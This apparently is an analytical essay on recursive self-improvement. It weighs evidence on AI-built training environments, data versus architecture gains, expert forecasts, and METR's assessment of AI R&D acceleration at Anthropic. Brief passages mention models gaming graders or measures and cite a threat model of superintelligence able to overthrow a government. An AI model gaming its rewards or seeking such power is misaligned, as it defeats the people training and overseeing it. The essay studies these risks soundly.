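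In another recent experiment, the gains stopped early. *LegoEnv* (2026) describes a system that creates environments by recombining modules. The researchers trained a 27-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,516 of these environments. The pass rate on the test tasks rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% by step 40, then fluctuated within that range. The improvement was not statistically significant. The training reward kept rising, so the model was still getting better at the training tasks without improving further on the test tasks.

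LegoEnv also reports that, after supervised training on its tasks, two weaker models became five to eight points worse at recognising requests they should decline. Every task required some change, so the training never rewarded leaving things unchanged. A model that writes its own curriculum could easily repeat such an omission in every round, and only an outside test would reveal it.

*VICO* (2026) trains one model to adapt visual environments while another learns from them, and beats the best earlier self-training method by 4.3% on average across eight tests. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that the company Induction Labs trained a model on experience the model had discovered itself, and that this model outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on a command-line test. Both results are comparisons at a single point, so they don't show whether the gains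 would continue with further rounds.

### How much of the building AI already does

AI companies and their suppliers use models for far more of this work than the experiments suggest. Reflection AI's agents, for example, turned old software fixes into finished tasks. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a summer 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt said companies were using "huge amounts of AI labor" to build environments. He considers models fairly good at this once they have some idea of what the environment should be. He gave no figures, and AI companies don't publish the share of the work that models do.

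Quality is still a problem. Fan and colleagues collected 47,678 public command-line environments and kept only 127, although they rejected some for being too easy for Claude Opus 5 rather than faulty.

Greenblatt and his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, disagreed about how much human experts still matter. Greenblatt thinks environments have improved since 2024 mainly because companies have learned which ones to build and how to structure them. He thinks AI research would have gone almost as well with a quarter as much expert-made data. Patel answered that buyers evidently value this expertise, citing a press report that Google was paying nearly $2 billion for Mechanize. Greenblatt replied that labs spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel countered that the economy would stop without oil, even though oil makes up only about 1.5% of it.

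Patel is right that something essential can account for a small share of spending. But the Mechanize purchase doesn't show that human labour is scarce, because Google may have been paying for knowledge of how to design environments. Greenblatt considers that kind of knowledge important, and once a company has it, models can apply it many times.

### Is there a threshold?

In the September 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt expected gains to come gradually rather than at a threshold, because models would help people build mediocre environments well before models could build excellent ones alone.

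He also guessed roughly when models could do most of the work themselves, with people only making suggestions. Engineers take perhaps a few days to build a good new class of environments, so he thought a model would need a time horizon of at least 24 hours at 80% reliability. He expected this in "maybe like 3 years", or around autumn 2028.

In November 2026, METR put the best public models' time horizons at up to 27 hours at 50% reliability. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter, so this figure doesn't show that models have reached 24 hours at 80% reliability. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, or about five and a half hours, reaching 24 hours would take a little over two more doublings, or about eight months at the recent pace of one every 3.6 months. If it is a tenth as long, it would take about 11 months. In both cases, models would get there in 2027, roughly a year earlier than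 Greenblatt guessed.

The guess could be wrong in either direction. METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, whereas building an environment also requires noticing that a task is unrealistic or that a grader is easy to fool. On the other hand, an environment is easy to divide into parts, and a model that succeeds half the time may be good enough if the company can reliably recognise failed attempts and discard them.

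Developments since 2025 mostly fit Greenblatt's expectation that models would help gradually. Models now do much of the work of building environments, but people still decide much of what to build, which limits how much the whole cycle can speed up. The cycle could still accelerate later, when the human share of the work becomes small.

### Choosing what to teach

Deciding what to build may be much harder to automate than building it. Writing a grader in Python is a general skill, but choosing what to train on may depend on knowing the subject. A model that builds an environment for tax advice has to know which mistakes clients care about, and notice when the model it is training has learned a quirk of the simulated tax office that real ones don't have. If this judgement is a separate skill in every profession, getting better at teaching chemistry would not make a model much better at teaching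 tax law, and the cycle of models improving their own training would have to start again in each field.

One reply is that a learner needs less expertise to ask a good question than to answer it. Someone working through a textbook notices points that don't make sense. A model could do the same and turn each point into a task with a checkable answer. Solving these tasks would help it understand the next chapter well enough to find new questions there, so it wouldn't need to know the whole subject in advance.

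It seems plausible that models could build their own training environments for subjects with good textbooks and clear answers. The idea is less convincing for work where beginners can mistake failure for success, because a model that made the same error would have no reason to create a task to correct it. Even where the method works, each new skill could require a lot of compute. In that case, models might be able to learn any skill a company chose, but not every skill at once. A company could partly overcome this limit by training a specialist model for each field and letting other models delegate to it. The improvement would then be spread across many models rather than concentrated in one.

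Cindy Wu, a machine learning researcher, broadens the objection, arguing that defining a measure a model can't game is most of the work of building general AI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. These measures could guide the search for better learning methods, but they don't show which exercises would make a model better at giving tax advice. Patel's answer therefore supports the case for the research route more than the case for the direct one.

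Another difficulty would arise once models surpass the best people. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) observes that companies currently get much of their training material from human experts and human-built software. For instance, a lab can ask a model to recreate an existing program. Beyond human level, there would be no human work to copy, so models would have to design exercises that demand better work than any that exists.

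Forethought still expects progress to accelerate, partly because hard challenges are easier to construct and check than to solve. It argues that losing human material would make every later step harder by about the same amount. If each step took 50% longer than it otherwise would, each could still be shorter than the one before. This assumes the slowdown stays constant. In the earlier example, where *l/b* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 16% less time than the last. If the slowdown factor grew by 19% with every doubling, it would cancel the acceleration. The slowdown could plausibly grow, because graders have to become more reliable as tasks get harder.

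### What the pretraining studies show

If better data has driven most past progress, automating the production of data could matter a great deal. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from data. By his account, Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as the older Llama 2 but performs far better because its training data are much closer to the skills that people test. He based this on experience and offered no measurements of his own.

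Millidge took the need for so much tailored practice as a sign that general AI was further off, as Patel did later that year. He compared the environment business to the era of expert systems, when programmers tried to write down what specialists knew. He expected trying to cover every task by hand to be very expensive and slow, and unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence.

His argument is strongest if people keep doing most of the work. But finding missing skills, building environments and training models in them could become automatic. A company that automated these steps would be able to train models for new jobs quickly, even if each model needed far more examples than a person does.

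Millidge also proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data to see whether the designs or the data made the difference. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, ran a version of this test for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer data gave the same performance with 12 times less compute, and the newer designs with 3.7 times less. The two gains were largely independent.

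Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that data quality may explain most software progress. It adds that much of the measured gain may come from a few design changes that help more as training gets larger. Patel and Han could hardly have detected these, because their biggest runs used about one thirty-thousandth of the compute that trained GPT-3. They also point out that carefully filtered text helps small models more than large ones, and that many new designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

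Patel and Han's result is a poor guide to RL environments for two other reasons. Most of the improvement in their data came from better ways of selecting text already on the web, which doesn't help when the tasks don't exist yet. They also say that many of the recent gains in AI came from RL, which they did not study.

Greenblatt notes that automated researchers could make this kind of progress, since they can try a new filter, train a model and measure the result. Patel stresses that the people who improved the data were machine learning researchers with no special knowledge of other fields. The same approach could work for environments, but each trial would probably take more compute. The largest runs in Patel and Han's study would take about seven hours on one H100 chip running at 400 trillion operations a second. The smaller comparisons in Khatri and colleagues' study of RL took about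 3,500 chip-hours each. Khatri and colleagues used much bigger models, but RL researchers can't shrink their models as far, because a model that never succeeds at a task learns nothing from it.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Greenblatt described an experiment that would address environments more directly. Anthropic's Mythos 5 would design a complete post-training programme, using the best current methods and internet data but very little help from human experts. A rival programme would use 2024 methods and a great deal of expert help. Greenblatt expects the Mythos 5 programme to do quite well. One complication he mentioned is that Mythos 5 might not be able to produce a model more capable than itself, which the direct route to an explosion would require.

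## Automated AI research as a route to general progress

A company that aims to automate AI research doesn't need environments for every profession, because a model that excelled at this research could find training methods that improve all its successors.

Patel used to doubt this. In 2025 he took the labs' purchases of environments as a sign that general AI was far off, and earlier in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reverses that view. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He points out that AI is already speeding up research inside the labs, as METR concluded after three months at Anthropic. The rest of his case is an argument:

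1. AI research has many targets that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen.
2. RL makes models excellent at work with checkable targets, as it has in mathematics.
3. The training methods that such models discover will improve later models at most things, not only at the target used to find them.
4. A model with a narrow skill in AI research can therefore lead to models with broad ability.

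Patel doesn't claim the automated researcher would be good at everything. He calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence because it can solve famous open problems but can't edit his videos. Yet it does nearly everything far better than GPT-3 did. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

### Do better methods help with everything?

There is some historical support for the idea that narrow research can produce broad gains. Researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, to beat the best existing translation systems. It also turned out to be good at predicting any kind of text and at generating images. Labs first debugged reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and people now use them in many other fields. Patel concludes that a real advance in learning improves results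 on many different measures.

But these examples are all successes. Few people remember the tricks that raised scores on one benchmark and didn't help elsewhere, and an automated search that tries a million changes will find many more such tricks. A lab can filter them out by testing each promising change on tasks unrelated to the search, but only if it has good tests for those tasks.

Some discoveries apply to every model without adding new abilities. Faster training code, for example, makes every model cheaper to train. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, thinks automated research will mostly bring gains of this sort. Measures such as tokens per second per chip or the cost of an answer are easy to check, and companies have already cut the cost of serving a model by 10 to 30% after announcing its price. Lambert expects AI agents to bring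 training and serving software close to the limits of the hardware within a few years. He also thinks it reasonable to predict that pretraining research will be automated in two to three years, at least for choosing the architecture and data of the current kind of model. But he doesn't expect the resulting models to be dramatically different in nature.

A lab could still use the savings for larger models or more RL, but further savings run out as the software nears the chip's maximum speed.

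### What the results in mathematics show

Mathematics is Patel's best evidence that models can overtake people wherever a computer can check the work. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026 OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours.

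Within days of Patel's essay, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). In the same week, Anthropic and OpenAI posted separate proofs, five hours apart, that VP is not VNP, a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory (Bauschard, 2026, *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*).

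People posed all of these problems. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord argues that choosing the problem is often at least half the work. There are more possible mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond, but had to work through them all, would not reach an interesting one before the stars burned out.

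Ord also makes the point with information theory. If stating a theorem takes 200 bits, the question of whether it is true already contains 199 of them, and the answer supplies one. A proof contains far more than one bit, so this measures what the answer adds and is a poor guide to how hard the answer is to find. Ord rates the invention of new fields higher still. The main ideas behind curved and higher-dimensional geometry needed no advanced mathematics, and someone could have explained them to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand, but nobody thought of them for two thousand years.

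Ord says there is very little evidence on whether AI can do these things. There is no good benchmark for asking the right question, so there is also no good reward for training a model to ask it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, expects more of AI. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), he takes as a premise that AI will soon be robustly superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics, which would include choosing problems.

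Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions, and that AI research needs this ability less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so settling a long list of random conjectures would be worth little to them, but a lab wants a training recipe that works, even if nobody knows why. Patel also cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Before 2017, many researchers had already seen that attention, its central mechanism, could help with parallel training and passing information across long sequences. Models are good at this kind of work, in which persistence and wide reading turn up a combination that specialists have missed.

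He is right about the difference in purpose, but having a target doesn't determine which question to ask. A researcher who wants a model to predict text better must still choose among countless possible changes, and Ord's argument about the number of statements applies to those changes too. The search is easier in one respect, because a change that improves the score slightly can suggest a better one, whereas most failed proofs have no score to improve.

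In other respects AI research is harder. Lean can check a proof conclusively with little compute, whereas checking a training recipe requires an experiment with noisy results, and Khatri and colleagues found that small experiments can favour the wrong recipe. The mathematical results are therefore good evidence that models can become superhuman at well-defined research problems, but weaker evidence about how fast a lab could improve its models with the same skill.

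### Can anyone define the target?

Cindy Wu argues that defining a measure a model can't game is most of the work, which challenges the first premise. Wu adds that this work has to be done in the data and environments, where mistakes take a lot of work to fix later. The claim that AI will simply automate the data doesn't address this problem.

Patel splits the objection into two questions: whether good measures of general progress exist, and whether labs can produce data that improves models on those measures. He proposes four such measures.

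To measure how well a model predicts unseen text, a lab keeps some text out of training and checks how much probability the model gives to each token that comes next. The usual measure, called loss or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this measure is the key to following progress in AI, because most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict.

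Loss has a better record as a measure than many people expected. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, recalls that some people there once thought, wrongly, that minimising loss would never lead to intelligence, because the parts that mattered made up so little of the total that noise would drown them out (张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*). Loss is also still falling (Raschka, 2026, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*), so an automated researcher would have something left to improve.

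But a loss figure doesn't show which abilities a model has. OpenAI reported a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 on a set of its own code, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics (overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026)). If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 40% to about 47%. Nobody could have predicted from that increase that models would soon resolve famous conjectures.

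Loss also misses some kinds of progress. OpenAI says that letting a model reason in writing doesn't reduce its loss, and Kaplan found nearly the same loss in GPT-4o and o1, though their abilities differ greatly. An automated researcher in 2023 that optimized only for loss would have had no reason to invent reasoning models. A lab can also lower loss without making its model more generally able by training on material that resembles the test set, which for OpenAI's test would mean more code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one measure among several, which seems about right.

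Measuring how quickly a model learns an unfamiliar video game comes closer to testing what people can do and models can't, which is to pick up something new from a little experience. The measure doesn't depend on how the model works, so it would still be useful if something replaced the transformer. But it is hard to keep the games unfamiliar. A model that has practised on ten thousand games will recognise most of what it meets in the next one, and its score will rise whether or not it has become better at learning in general. Games also give quick feedback and restart from the same point each time, unlike a lawsuit or a new job. The measure probably tracks learning in that sort of setting quite well, but how far the skill carries over to office work is an open question, as it is for any other environment.

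**General relativity from old books.** In this test, a model trained only on texts from before 1700 would have to work out general relativity. Success would answer much of Ord's doubt about new ideas. But the test would be a poor guide for research, because if the model always fails, researchers can't tell whether their latest change helped. Failure wouldn't mean much either, since Einstein relied on nineteenth-century work on electromagnetism and curved geometry, and there is far less text from before 1700 than modern pretraining uses. A series of smaller discoveries, each with a later cut-off date, would give researchers more feedback. They would have to keep later ideas from leaking into the training exercises, because the people writing those exercises would know the answers.

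Solutions to open mathematics problems are very hard to fake when a computer checks the proofs, and no model can have trained on the answer to a problem that was still open. But solving them mainly measures mathematical ability, which can run far ahead of other abilities, as in Patel's own example of a model that solves Millennium problems but can't edit a video.

The four measures are more useful together, because a change that improved all of them would be hard to dismiss as a trick. But none of them covers work where success is a matter of judgement. 张 reports a conversation in which Patel himself said that models with better scores on the benchmarks used after pretraining aren't necessarily models that users like, and Schulman agreed.

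On data, Patel relies on his earlier point that past improvements came from machine learning researchers with no other expertise. That is fair for pretraining, but Wu's objection is mostly about the training that comes afterwards. Lambert writes that many researchers think much of what they buy from environment vendors is "frankly crap", though the leading labs still find the purchases worthwhile. He thinks the flaws are clearly fixable, but they show that labs with large budgets and strong reasons to define good targets often fail to do so. Wu is therefore probably right that this part of AI research will be slow to automate. Wu's case is much weaker for pretraining and for making software run faster, where the targets already exist.

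### Who chooses the goal?

Schulman, now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, believes the job people will keep longest is deciding what they want. He says a lab needs a large team for the last stages of training because people have to judge how the model should behave in a great many situations. An AI system could do all the technical work and still need someone to specify the aim.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, thinks that keeping a research programme going without people is a harder problem. The system has to keep setting goals, working towards them and judging the results for a long time without going badly wrong. Millidge suggests that this could be a new case of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle most with what people find easiest.

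Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten, distinguishes research that optimises a known target from open-ended research that changes the target. DeepMind had hoped to reach intelligence through games, but Alec Radford at OpenAI chose instead to train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. O'Neill attributes that choice to a flash of human intuition rather than to optimisation, and says nobody knows whether AI can make a similar leap.

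One reply is that people could keep choosing the goals while AI does everything else. This would greatly speed up research if the choices took little time. It works best for lasting goals, such as predicting the next token, which has guided pretraining since the first GPT model. It works less well for deciding each day which experiment to run next. O'Neill considers making that decision, and absorbing enough information to make it well, the real limit on a researcher's productivity.

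The three gave Patel very different forecasts at the end of their September conversation. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, lists them:

| | Tenfold productivity for AI researchers | AI better than top experts at all computer-based work |
|---|---|---|
| Schulman | About 2 years | 3–4 years |
| Millidge | Finds 2 years plausible | About 5 years in the areas labs focus on, perhaps longer elsewhere |
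| O'Neill | 5–10 years | 5–10 years |

Schulman expects AI research to be automated early because it consists largely of code and mathematics, which suit AI. O'Neill says that automating AI research is roughly equivalent to superintelligence, since both depend on learning continually and combining very large amounts of information, and gives the same range for both milestones.

This disagreement matters because the research route is a shortcut only if AI can master AI research well before it masters most other work. If O'Neill is right, a company would have to solve the general problem first, and the research route would save little. The evidence so far somewhat supports Schulman, because models are much better at coding and mathematics than at most office work. But coding and mathematics may be the easy part of a researcher's job.

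### Can the present methods find their own successor?

In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), O'Neill raises a further worry by comparing AI progress with Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. That growth looked smooth for decades, but sustaining it took a series of distinct inventions. In AI, pretraining ran into diminishing returns, and RL arrived in time to sustain progress. If the next stage needs another invention of that size, models trained in today's environments may be unable to find it, even if the environments are about AI research. Running a million copies wouldn't necessarily help. If the models couldn't find it, progress would level off.

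Patel asked whether the missing invention would be harder than anything researchers had found since 2012. O'Neill replied that anyone who knew the answer would be close to making the invention. Patel thinks it would be strange if progress continued as it has since 2012 but stopped short of AI that is better than people at research, including at coming up with new approaches. He compares this to chess, where programs improved steadily from the 1980s, but human experts went quite suddenly from always winning, as they had for years, to never winning.

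The chess comparison shows how steady improvement can have a sudden effect, but not that the improvement will continue, which is what O'Neill doubts. Douglas's account of the transformer is a better reply, because it suggests that a major invention combined parts that had already been published. RL for language models also applied an old method to a new kind of system. If most breakthroughs are like these, models that can read the whole literature and try many ideas should find more of them. Radford's choice of target looks different, since there was no score to show that it was promising before anyone had tried it at scale. Both kinds of breakthrough have happened, and a few examples can't show which kind will come next.

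### How many experiments can a lab afford?

An army of AI researchers would still have to share the lab's chips. At $3 per chip-hour, the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2026 would pay for any one of the following:

| Size of each experiment | Cost of each | Number the budget would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 chip-hours, like the smaller comparisons in Khatri and colleagues' RL study | $10,500 | 1.8 million |
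| 100,000 chip-hours, like that study's longest run | $300,000 | 63,000 |
| 33 million chip-hours | $100 million | 190 |

Automated researchers could therefore run an enormous number of small experiments but very few large ones. How much they achieved would depend on whether small experiments predict the results of large ones.

Small experiments can be useful. Patel and Han's study of pretraining data used at most about $100,000 of computing time and produced a clear result, though only for small models. Better forecasting would allow more research on the same budget, and models could probably save computing time by monitoring runs closely and stopping failures early.

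Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that this would be enough. For software alone to produce an explosion, AI would have to make tenfold improvements in how efficiently it uses a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed stock of real data, many times over, before the gains run out. Erdil says in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that there isn't enough evidence to give this a high probability. The growth model described earlier doesn't settle the question either.

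### From the data centre to the world

Millidge gave another reason why superintelligence might not exist by 2036. AI could become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, but still do little outside them because of a persistent gap between simulation and reality. Schulman describes something similar from his own experience. People are amazed by a new model at first, but after about a month it starts to feel dumb because they keep running into things it is still bad at. He says this cycle could repeat more often than people expect.

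Millidge himself thinks a lasting gap between training environments and real work is unlikely, because he already sees models generalising from RL. The gap is also smaller for AI research than for most jobs, because its experiments run on computers. A training environment can use the same code and the same kind of chips as the real work, so what succeeds in training should mostly succeed in practice.

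The difficulty returns when the lab wants the gains to reach other fields. A system confined to a data centre may run short of good problems as well as good answers. It can invent exercises about hospitals, but only patients and staff can show which ones are wrong, and that feedback arrives only as fast as ordinary hospital work produces it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks superintelligence is arriving, but he too says, according to 虎嗅网, that the remaining gaps are in pipelines, experiments and practical knowledge of each field.

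Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, argues in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) that a system trained entirely in data centres could still have abilities that leave people very little chance of competing with it. Without a slowdown, he sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year.

Christiano and the sceptics may be talking about different abilities. A system that outdid people at programming, persuasion and planning could be very powerful while remaining a mediocre nurse or plumber. Someone worried about a takeover would care mainly about the first three abilities. Patel's forecast for 2030 covers every field, including work like nursing and plumbing, so the gap between simulation and the world is a bigger problem for him than for Christiano.

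When a reader who uses AI at work every day said that nothing there resembled the forecast, Patel agreed that current models are worse than people at almost everything. But he thinks this is weak evidence about AI research, where models don't have to wait for the rest of the world to adapt.

### Lambert's middle position

Lambert expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI but much of the benefit is lost. He argues that the research labs can automate is too narrow to speed up overall progress massively while each new step costs exponentially more. Adding more agents in parallel brings diminishing returns. Limited chips and money, along with office politics, also hold back the building of large models, and AI can do little about these constraints.

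He also doubts that labs can keep devoting the same share of their growing computing power to their own research, especially if they go public and investors examine the costs. On this view, self-improvement helps sustain the current pace of progress, which would otherwise slow as costs rise.

Lambert accepts that designing and running experiments could soon be ten times faster, but he doesn't expect the same speedup in forming hypotheses, building intuition and getting colleagues to agree on what the results mean. If those tasks take 30% of a researcher's time and AI makes the other 70% ten times faster, the whole job takes 37% as long as before. The researcher then gets 2.7 times as much done, which is a large gain but far short of an explosion.

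The calculation assumes that people still have to understand the results before the work can continue. Patel would say they don't, because a lab can use a recipe it can't explain. Labs have done this for years, which makes Lambert's claim about understanding less persuasive for pretraining than for science as a whole. Lambert's point about cost is harder to answer, since a bigger experiment needs more chips whether or not anyone understands the results.

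Lambert says he would change his mind if AI made a fundamental breakthrough that required imagination. He also admits that the labs may have seen alarming results they haven't published.

### The odds of an explosion before 2029

In late November 2026, Patel brought Erdil together for a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil gave about 20%, and at one point said 10 to 20%.

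Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He thinks progress would then probably speed up a lot, and present weaknesses, such as the huge amount of data that models need, would disappear fairly quickly. He and Erdil disagree mostly because Erdil doubts that software alone can produce an explosion. Others who expect rapid progress are a little more cautious about the date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an AI system able to take over AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%.

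Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that their probabilities of an explosion, 50% and 20% respectively, are not hugely far apart. A single observation that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't would move Erdil from odds of one to four (20%) to even odds (50%). They also agreed that society needs a workable plan in either case, and that antagonising China is a mistake if the plan may require a global treaty.

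They disagree much more about what happens if no explosion comes. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Combined with the 20%, this leaves a probability of roughly 30% for the eleven years from 2029, or less than 3 percentage points a year, compared with about 10 points a year before then. Erdil seems to think that the feedback loop might become self-sustaining in the next two years, and that if it doesn't, progress through the remaining obstacles will be slow.

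He thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. He still puts full automation in 2040, which suggests that he wouldn't regard success at games as a sign that general ability was close. Kokotajlo gives full automation in 2027 only slightly better than even odds, so if people are still running AI research at the end of that year, that alone will be weak evidence against his forecast.

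## What measurements of AI progress show so far

Until November 2026, nearly everything the public knew about how much AI speeds up AI research came from the companies doing the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on much closer access than the public had. METR's staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and did the work of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models.

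Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the analysis. Anthropic had a reason to make its progress look fast, because it was about to sell shares to the public, and a reason to make it look slow, because its chief executive had urged the industry to slow down in September.

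Most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. (A task is well specified if the instructions make clear what counts as success and someone can check the result.) The team added that it would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

### Where the doubling comes from

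The public part of the case depends on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots the scores over time, fits one straight line before a chosen date and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

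METR also knew when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could include models the company never released. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which redraws METR's chart in several ways, reports that the later line rises 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier pace, the earlier pace was about 15 points a year.

| Analysis | Later pace relative to earlier pace |
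|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay's fit, with a one-time jump as well | 1.63 |

The 95% interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR said that most of the alternative assumptions in the second row fit the data about equally well. Capability has no natural unit, and the choice of scale can make the acceleration almost disappear.

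METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poorer guide to ability, and 1.9 may be about right for Anthropic. Brinsa mentions that Anthropic may also have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration.

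A single jump can also look like a faster pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that, judging by the public models alone, progress could have jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. The unreleased models are evidence against this, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay shows that a jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. So progress at Anthropic has probably sped up, but we can't tell from the public data whether it is now 40% faster or twice as fast.

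### How much of it AI causes

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The pace rose by about 14 index points a year, so AI would account for roughly 11 points and everything else for 3. Without AI's help, Anthropic would have gained about 18 points a year. If the true acceleration is only 1.4-fold, AI would account for about 5 points.

The 80% is a subjective judgement, and METR called it substantially uncertain. METR confidently ruled out the rival explanation that Anthropic had started to scale up its training compute faster. But it thought causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Anthropic's staff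 disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Readers can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could say where a redaction mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

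According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. This redaction matters a great deal for judging whether an explosion is possible, because outsiders can't tell whether METR found that scarce compute and the work people still do are weak limits or merely found no data on them.

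### What Anthropic says about itself

Anthropic had published its own estimate in August, in a report on the risks of its models. The public version said that AI was making the company's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

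In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the February version of the report. In May 2026 it wrote that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

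Other figures from Anthropic are much higher than two. METR collected several of them in July 2026:

| What the figure measures | Reported increase |
|---|---|
| Staff's estimates in informal polls, October 2026 | about 12-fold |
| Lines of code merged, with Mythos | 8-fold |
| Self-reported productivity, with Mythos Preview | about 4-fold |
| METR's estimate of the pace of model improvement | about 2-fold |

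The poll comes from Brinsa's account of METR's visit, in which employees voted with emoji on Slack. METR treated it as very loose evidence.

These figures differ partly because they measure different things. An engineer who works four times as fast may spend the extra time on jobs that were not worth doing before. METR's July note on researcher productivity (2026) considers the possibility that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than 20-fold, but that this code is worth only 5 to 20% as much as normal code. If the amount of code rose eightfold and all the growth came from low-stakes code, the value of the output would rise only 1.35-fold to 2.4-fold. Producing more code, even good code, also doesn't shorten training runs.

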